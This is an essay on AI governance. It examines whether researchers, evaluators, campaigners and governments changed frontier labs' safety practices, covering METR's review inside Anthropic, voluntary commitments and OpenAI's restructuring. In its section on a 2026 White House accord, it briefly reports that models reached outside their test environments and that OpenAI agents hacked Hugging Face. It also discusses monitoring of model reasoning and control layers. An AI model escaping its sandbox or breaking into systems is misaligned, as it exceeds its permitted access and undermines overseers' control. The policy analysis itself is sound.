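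The researchers asked developers to measure how well monitors could follow a model's reasoning, report the results in its model card (the document on testing and risks published with it), and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. They did not ask developers to give up a more capable model because its reasoning was unreadable, which would be the expensive step.

OpenAI published a set of tests for this purpose in December 2025, five months later. Companies have also let outsiders read the reasoning. For the pilot study in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning. Anthropic also provided visible reasoning for ten business days before it released Claude Mythos 5.1, according to METR (2026).

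This is hard to call outside persuasion, because researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and OpenAI's own researchers had warned in March 2025 against training models to make their reasoning look acceptable. Developers also have their own reasons to want readable reasoning, since it helps them find out why a model failed. The paper's main achievement was probably getting competitors to state a shared norm before any of them had much to lose by following it.

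### Welfare measures and public input

In November 2024 Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, including the philosopher David Chalmers, published *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. They argued there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would soon be conscious or have morally significant interests of their own. They asked companies to acknowledge the question, assess their systems for signs of consciousness, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern.

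Anthropic has done the most in response. It announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, and in August it allowed two of its Claude models to end persistently abusive conversations. That November it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The research programme came less than six months after the report, but Anthropic had not needed much persuading. It had supported an early project behind the report, and it had hired one of the co-authors, Kyle Fish, before publication. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and had no such involvement, called the study of model welfare premature and dangerous.

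In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and had compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It found broad agreement. Where the preferences differed from the Spec and OpenAI accepted the participants' view, it clarified the wording.

OpenAI rejected or postponed the more awkward suggestions. Participants were more willing than the company to let models tailor political content to individual users, but it refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. It agreed in principle that adults should be able to get sexual content but said it needed to do more work on providing it safely. Because OpenAI had chosen the questions and decided which answers to accept, the exercise resembled market research more than a vote.

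### Which proposals succeed?

None of these proposals required a company to give up revenue or delay a model when it agreed. Most also benefited the company. A safety framework gives it something to show regulators and business customers, and readable reasoning helps its engineers. The testers' letter, which achieved the least, offered the companies less because its proposals would have made it easier for strangers to embarrass them.

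Personal ties also seem to matter, although they don't prove that Anthropic was merely rewarding its friends. It may have hired Fish and Karnofsky because it already agreed with them, in which case that agreement explains both the hiring and the policy. The clearest pattern is that companies were willing to adopt a practice but usually kept the power to decide whether they were following it. An outside evaluator with access to a company's confidential information could change that, and in 2026 METR got more access to Anthropic than it had before.

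### METR inside Anthropic

METR's earlier reviews that year had some effect. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report of 11 February on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, and received a revised version on 3 March. In May METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR criticised the survey's small sample and vague questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

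METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and called what Anthropic had presented "inadequate to establish this". It expected Anthropic to revise the public text and wrote an updated review to cover the changes. These corrections are modest, but they are the closest example here of pure persuasion, because METR could not threaten Anthropic with a penalty.

METR had also objected that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research. The company's policy now counts a doubling in the pace of progress as well as a model that could replace its researchers. METR's criticism may have contributed to the change, although Anthropic's 2024 policy had already mentioned "dramatic acceleration".

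The larger investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the assessment that lists what METR saw, including training data on computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

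The terms for such work improved while it was going on. Anthropic had been able to edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 tests. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could also have vetoed their separate review of the August report's section on misaligned models, though it removed nothing from the review.

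In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and on 15 October the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. Anthropic said it wanted to be accountable to the public but could not publish everything relevant to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received desks and company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic could not veto publication of their conclusions but could insist on removing sensitive details.

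METR published its main findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least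 know how much the findings rest on evidence they cannot check.

Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Knowing the split would have been especially useful to outsiders, given OpenAI's record with the computing power it promised its safety team.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR cannot restrain Anthropic at all because it has too few staff and many social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. The November assessment gives this argument some support. Bot Mutiny notes that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. METR still criticised the redactions, as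 well as the company's risk report.

### Did the criticism change anything?

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two, the threshold in its safety policy. In the private version, quoted by Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that they had not.

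Anthropic changed its position over the next few days, as Zinner shows by comparing versions of the documents it had to file before selling shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's reports came out three days later. On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

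The order of events is consistent with METR having influenced the decision. Its staff had been in Anthropic's building since August, and Anthropic read their reports before publication to redact them, so it knew what METR would publish when it changed the filing on 2 November. Afterwards, people who had read Anthropic's policy closely also disagreed with it publicly. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not taken part in the investigation, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* on 6 November that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

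Legal risk and Anthropic's own data also plausibly explain the declaration. American law makes a company liable for misleading investors in these filings, so Anthropic's lawyers had reason to want a franker statement whatever METR thought. That data was moving in the same direction as METR's, and Anthropic based its decision on forecasts, while METR had mostly measured past progress. Anthropic has not said that METR persuaded it. METR probably made it harder for the company to keep describing the speed-up as comfortably below a factor of two, but the public evidence doesn't show that the declaration would have come later without METR.

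Anthropic also did not draw much attention to the change. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision, and on 12 November the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was still the August report. Once the threshold is met, the policy calls for Anthropic to record AI development more closely, do more security research and systematically test whether models are safe. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

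## Do companies keep the promises they make to governments?

Governments have asked frontier AI developers for some of the same things researchers have, such as safety tests and published reports, but governments can also threaten to pass laws. Since 2023, most of their requests have ended in voluntary commitments, public promises that no law enforces. Companies have usually kept the promises that took little effort and were easy to check. They delivered several of the others late, or afterwards said they had promised less.

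### How a meeting becomes a promise

The first commitments came out of two meetings at the White House. On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to let the public test their models that August at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. They kept that promise, and more than 2,000 people took part. The event had a fixed date and an audience, and the companies got free testing.

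On 21 July 2023, President Biden hosted seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises. They promised to pay people to attack their models in search of dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and each other, protect their model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, report what their models could and could not do, study harm to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

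Both sides gained from this arrangement. The administration could announce results without waiting for Congress, and the companies could show they were acting before anyone forced them to. The companies also knew rules might follow. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the text, records that the administration was preparing an executive order and intended to seek legislation. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

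Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their promises. The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version covered any new model more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The journalists O'Brien and Miller reported that the White House had consulted other countries about the commitments before announcing them. The next promises came at an international summit on AI safety, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk attended, along with ministers from more than two dozen countries. On the second day, a group of governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help test the most capable models before and after release. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do this, and later renamed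 it the AI Security Institute.

The agreement did not require any company to hand over a particular model by a particular date. In April 2024 Politico reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had not yet let the British institute test their newest models before release. Anthropic gave the institute early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, and the institute tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. Both companies did what they had agreed to do, but took between seven months and a year to start.

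The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a more precise promise. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

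By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by March 2025. Meta is the best test of the summit's influence because it published its first framework in the week before the Paris deadline, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had theirs. xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models, and promised a final version within three months. It published that version in August 2025, about three months late.

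The Seoul deadline probably caused some companies to write rules they would not otherwise have written, or not so soon. It had less effect on what the rules required, since the companies still set their own thresholds, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise of a unilateral pause.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The fullest check on any of these promises covers the eight White House commitments from 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no questions, using phrases from the text.

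The seventh commitment, on harm to society, shows how this worked. In it, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product, and to advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues turned it into four questions, one for each part. To get the point for trust and safety, a company had to publicly identify such a team and publish evidence that it had enough resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection got the point. Google, for example, had made the team's assessments part of its preparations for launching a model.

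Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the wording of the commitments left room for different views of what a company had promised.

The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, satisfying 25 of the 30 questions. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

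Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The three questions covered cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could reach the weights, and no company satisfied all three. Scores were also low, at 34 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who reported flaws, which fits independent testers' complaints in their open letter of March 2024.

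A company could keep a promise and still score zero, because the researchers gave a point only when they found evidence in the company's own publications, and they ignored leaks and press reports. They justified this rule by saying that the companies had made their promises in public, had said they supported transparency, and could raise their scores by publishing more. But only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required a company to publish anything.

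This method favours companies that publish a lot. A firm with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would get the same zero as a firm with no security. The bias is probably greatest for model weights, because describing the defences in detail could help a thief. Even so, for each of the three questions, at least one company had disclosed something, so the others could presumably have said more.

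Other features of the study made the scores too generous. Companies that did not make audio or image models automatically passed the questions on labelling AI-generated audio and images, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92 per cent. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect. Since the evidence came from the companies, a firm could score well by describing a policy it followed badly.

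The average of 52 per cent is therefore best read as the share of the promises for which an outsider could find public evidence. It is weak evidence of whether the White House changed any company's behaviour. For instance, every company reported its models' capabilities, but they would have advertised those anyway. A clearer effect might be the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American government's AI Safety Institute in August 2024, which gave officials access to their models. No other signatory met the test for sharing information with government.

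### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google scored 77 per cent in that study and satisfied most of the questions about public reporting. Three months after the study's cut-off date, it became the subject of the best-known dispute over a broken promise. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a model card. Paying subscribers could use the model that day, and anyone with a free account could use it within a week.

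When journalists asked about the missing card, Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card once the model was generally available. It published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. AI policy specialists complained that the card contained very little about dangerous capabilities. A fuller version on 28 April mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Google declared the model generally available on 17 June and published a long technical report the same day.

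Whether Google broke a promise depends on what counts as a "release". In 2023 it told the White House that it would publish reports for all significant new public releases, and in Seoul it again promised to report on what its models could do. Neither text set a deadline. Google published the first model card three weeks after the public could use the model, which would make it late if that was the release, but two months before it called the model generally available.

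The campaign group PauseAI took up the case and protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. On 29 August its British branch published an open letter in which 60 members of the UK Parliament, from several parties, accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns for children's rights online. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public could use it, to give a timetable for future safety reports, and to list which outside bodies had tested each model and when.

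Google DeepMind told Time that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the British institute was among the outside groups that had tested Gemini 2.5. But it also confirmed that the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March. The institute therefore could not have warned anyone before the public began using the model. Such early warning was the purpose of the agreement at the Bletchley summit, which Hassabis had attended.

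Google published model cards more promptly for its later releases. The card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a slower version of the model for harder problems, came out the day the model went on sale, 1 August 2025. Google also published first-day cards for Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026. It described both of these models as previews, so it had stopped using that label as a reason to delay a card.

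The parliamentarians' letter cannot explain the whole change, because the Deep Think card came out four weeks before the letter. The bad press in April and the protest in June came early enough to have contributed. Google also had a legal reason to prepare its reports sooner. At the end of July it said it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires a developer to give regulators a safety report by the time a model goes on the market. The campaigners got one thing they wanted, a prompt report, though Google never accepted that it had been late.

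Other developers had similar gaps that year. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish its model card until August. Both cases suggest that a promise to report on "significant" models lets the company decide which ones are significant.

### OpenAI's computing promise

OpenAI had the best score for the 2023 commitments, but it did much worse on a promise the study did not cover, to give computing power to its Superalignment team. On 5 July 2023, two weeks before the White House meeting, OpenAI offered the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. It made this promise to the public, not to a government, but members of the US Senate later tried to hold the company to it.

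The 20 per cent applied only to the computing power OpenAI had obtained by July 2023. The company was buying far more each year, so by the end of the four years the promised amount would have been a small fraction of what it was using. The team still didn't get that amount. When Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". According to Fortune's sources, managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips.

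Five senators asked OpenAI in July 2024 whether it would honour the commitment. On 1 August Altman wrote on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what it had said the previous July. The original announcement had covered only the Superalignment team's work. The new version could include ordinary work such as filtering harmful requests, which OpenAI needed in order to sell its products. Altman did not say what counted as a safety effort or how anyone could measure it.

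The senators got a public answer, but they could not make OpenAI give long-term research the computing power it had promised. The promise was also unusually easy to abandon quietly, because only people inside the company could see how it divided its chips.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Another way to hold companies to their word is to compare them in public. The Future of Life Institute grades companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*, in the hope that they will compete for a better reputation. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, press reports and the companies' answers to a survey.

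Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Since the previous winter, OpenAI had fallen from a C+ and xAI from a D, while Meta had risen from a D. No company did better than a D+ in what the institute calls existential safety, meaning preparation for a loss of control over very powerful systems.

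The panel was especially critical of broken promises, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. These pledges were central to the Seoul commitments, so the finding matters more than a small change in any company's grade.

The grades are less reliable. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several panel members share the institute's worries about advanced AI. One of them, Stuart Russell, had advised on its pause letter. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers add their own safeguards. Not answering the survey may also have lowered some companies' grades, as all three that failed were among the four that did not respond.

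Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but gave no example of a changed decision. Rising participation was his one piece of evidence that companies were paying attention. Almost none had wanted to take part at first, but five of the nine completed the survey in 2026. However, completing a survey takes little effort, and some of the companies that did so had weakened their pause pledges.

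### The White House accord of 2026

Three years after Biden's commitments, President Trump obtained a new set. He signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk, Brockman and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Musk signed for xAI, which had become part of his rocket company SpaceX. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the accord is about AI in general, which Trump prefers to call super intelligence.

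*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and oversee the fixes.

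The companies made the promise about breaking into systems in response to recent embarrassments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached outside their test environments, and in July OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The companies therefore had a strong reason to promise something whether or not the president asked.

The idea for the accord seems to have come from one of the companies. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, describes how Zuckerberg discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner and then sent a draft to the other executives. Huang helped win their support, and he and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch, but their companies did not sign. An accord that a company helped write is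 weak evidence that a government persuaded it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) also note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them.

The accord set no penalties and, at first, no dates. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", and its text stated that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

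Officials from Trump's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed deadlines with them, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

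None of these deadlines had arrived by early December, so no company had missed one. The six companies' records so far differ widely. The table shows their scores for the 2023 commitments alongside their grades from July 2026.

| Signatory | Score for the 2023 commitments | Safety index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C (Google DeepMind) |
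| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | Not graded |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Did not sign | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic already had parts of what the accord requires. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, and METR had been working inside Anthropic since August 2026, in a role close to what the accord means by an outside evaluator. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had published safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments, so an auditor would have at least some written rules to check. The accord would probably change SpaceX the most, since xAI had the worst record of the graded signatories.

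The December dates correct one weakness of the 2023 commitments, because an outsider can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the company chooses and pays the firm. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the public. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments require companies to publish what they had done, for instance six months after signing. Without such a requirement, an auditor could find serious faults at one of the six companies and the public might never hear of them.

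The administration may still have some influence over whether the companies comply. The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to consider how the government should handle AI (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines, so the task force will know which companies met them before it has to decide whether voluntary promises are enough.

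## What changed when officials could block a decision?

The White House accord carries no penalty, but in two other recent disputes officials had legal power to back their requests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have blocked OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. Both companies gave up more than any developer had in response to an open letter.

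### Why two states had a say over OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a charity, incorporated in Delaware and run from California. A charity has no owners, and its directors must use its assets for the purpose stated in its founding documents. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Members of the public generally can't sue directors who stray from a charity's purpose, so a state official acts on the public's behalf.

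In Delaware that official is the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because OpenAI did business and held charitable assets there. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites a state law that makes him primarily responsible for supervising such assets, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

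By 2024 the most valuable asset of OpenAI's charity was its control of a for-profit subsidiary, which it had created in 2019 to raise money from investors. The charity's board ran the subsidiary. OpenAI capped investors' returns and promised the charity everything above the cap. Investors and employees had to accept that the mission came before profit. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that this unusual structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission, and that the charity would govern any AGI the company built.

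Six months later the nonprofit's board fired Altman. After that, investors reportedly disliked nonprofit control, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, and OpenAI began planning to remove it.

### The plan, the letter and the reversal

OpenAI (2024) published the plan on 27 December. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. This company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI explained that it needed to raise more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares and a less unusual structure.

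On 9 April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 17 April, a different group addressed an open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), to both attorneys general. Goldman (2025) reported on 23 April that more than 30 experts had signed it, including nine former OpenAI employees.

The signatories asked the attorneys general to demand an explanation of how the plan would advance the charity's purpose, and to stop it if the nonprofit would lose control. They argued that building AGI was only a means to OpenAI's purpose, which was to make AGI go well for everyone. Since control of a leading AI company let the charity influence how AGI was built, no payment could make up for losing it. They listed six safeguards that the plan would remove or put in doubt:

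- a duty to put the mission before profit
- the attorneys general's power to enforce that duty
- the cap on investors' profits
- a board with a majority of independent directors
- the nonprofit's ownership of AGI
- the promise in OpenAI's charter to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI

Altman had described most of these to Congress as protections, and the signatories quoted his testimony.

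OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control. Altman told employees that the company had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders and having discussions with" the offices of the two attorneys general. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, gave the same reason and thanked both offices.

The reversal left most of the original plan in place. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI now confirmed that it would drop the profit caps. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many strong competitors.

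In a follow-up letter that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that "control" might mean little. A shareholder with most of the votes can usually elect a company's directors, but it cannot run the company day to day. Even directors chosen by the nonprofit would have to weigh the mission against profit. Only large shareholders could sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and the campaigners knew of no reported case of one doing so in Delaware, which had created this type of company more than a decade earlier. They asked the attorneys general to have the duty to the mission written into the company's founding certificate. They also wanted the nonprofit to be able to dismiss the company's directors, or to have some equally strong means of enforcement.

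### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions. The table compares the structure before the dispute, OpenAI's first plan, and the final terms.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
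|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit manages the business | The nonprofit is a minority shareholder | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Safety decisions | The mission comes before profit | Directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests | Directors may consider only the mission |
| Power to halt a release | Held by the nonprofit's safety committee | No power for the nonprofit | Held by the nonprofit's safety committee |
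| Nonprofit's stake | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right for the nonprofit |

The largest change from the plan concerns safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions and stop a model's release, even if the model's risks are within OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings. The first chair under the new terms was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who already led the committee.

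Most of these powers were not new. The California agreement specifies that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, and relies on a board document from September 2024. The attorneys general therefore stopped OpenAI from taking away a power the nonprofit already had. The nonprofit was still in a weaker position than under the 2019 structure, because it no longer managed the business and its mission no longer came first in decisions unrelated to safety.

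The improvement in the nonprofit's stake is also hard to measure. OpenAI never published the $30 billion figure, and the range of 9 to 19 per cent comes from dividing it by two estimates of the company's value, $340 billion and $157 billion. Part of the rise to $130 billion reflects OpenAI's growth over the year. Even so, 26 per cent of the higher January estimate would have been about $88 billion, almost three times the reported $30 billion.

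The number of concessions is a poor guide to how much OpenAI gave up. The California agreement lists 21 numbered terms before Bonta's promise not to object, and they vary in importance. In the first, OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California, which helped the state's economy but did little for humanity. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this among Bonta's achievements. In another term, OpenAI promised to keep taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers, but the term doesn't name any measures.

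Other terms made OpenAI's compliance easier to check than it had been under the voluntary commitments. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Its senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the company must give 21 days' notice before it changes its mission or transfers control. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change and charge the nonprofit for them. If the two sides disagree, a San Francisco court decides, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent.

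### How much did the open letter add?

OpenAI and Delaware gave similar accounts of the reversal. Jennings's office attributed it to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and Altman and Taylor mentioned the same discussions. Each side had a reason to say so, since Jennings is an elected official and OpenAI still needed her approval. But the attorneys general also had strong leverage. OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (15 May 2025) that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its structure. The investments it did obtain were conditional on changing that structure soon. A court case could therefore have hurt OpenAI by delaying the change, even if the states eventually lost.

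The attorneys general were concerned well before the letter. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, more than six months earlier, after hearing of OpenAI's intentions. The Markup (2025) reported in January that Bonta's office was already investigating and had asked how OpenAI would transfer assets out of the charity. Jennings later said that she had focused from the beginning on the mission, nonprofit control and fair treatment of the charity. Her own outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis also advised her, so she didn't depend on campaigners for the legal argument.

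The timing also weakens the case that the letter influenced OpenAI. The company changed course 12 days after the press reported the letter, which is a short time to redesign a structure on which billions of dollars depended. OpenAI may also have wanted to defend itself against a takeover bid from Musk. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help fend off such a bid. Those rights could have become the basis for the "control" that OpenAI announced in May.

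Altman may not have meant the people who signed the letter when he credited "civic leaders". In its reply to Bonta, OpenAI described talks with nonprofit organisations and a commission of community leaders that it had set up. In the same reply, OpenAI accused some of its critics of spreading a false story to help their own businesses, and singled out Musk, who was suing the company over its plans.

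There is better evidence that the campaigners influenced the details. In May they asked for the company's founding certificate to include a duty to the mission and for the nonprofit to be able to dismiss directors. By October OpenAI had accepted the second request and a narrower version of the first, limited to safety and security. It also agreed that the new company would follow the charter's principles, including the promise to help a rival that was close to AGI. The campaigners had listed that promise in April, and a lawyer in Jennings's office called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got". A good charity lawyer might have asked for all of this anyway, but the former employees knew the company well and had explained publicly what a weak form of control would leave out.

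The letters achieved much less where the attorneys general did not insist. The campaigners also asked OpenAI to keep the profit caps and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI, and it kept neither. The same people made all these requests with similar arguments, so the attorneys general's support probably explains most of the difference. If the campaigners persuaded OpenAI at all, they did so mainly by giving reasons to officials who could block its plans.

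This route is also hard to repeat, because the states had authority only through OpenAI's status as a charity, which its founders chose in 2015. Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and xAI began as ordinary companies or public benefit corporations, so no attorney general can block their restructurings on the same grounds.

### What the nonprofit still lost

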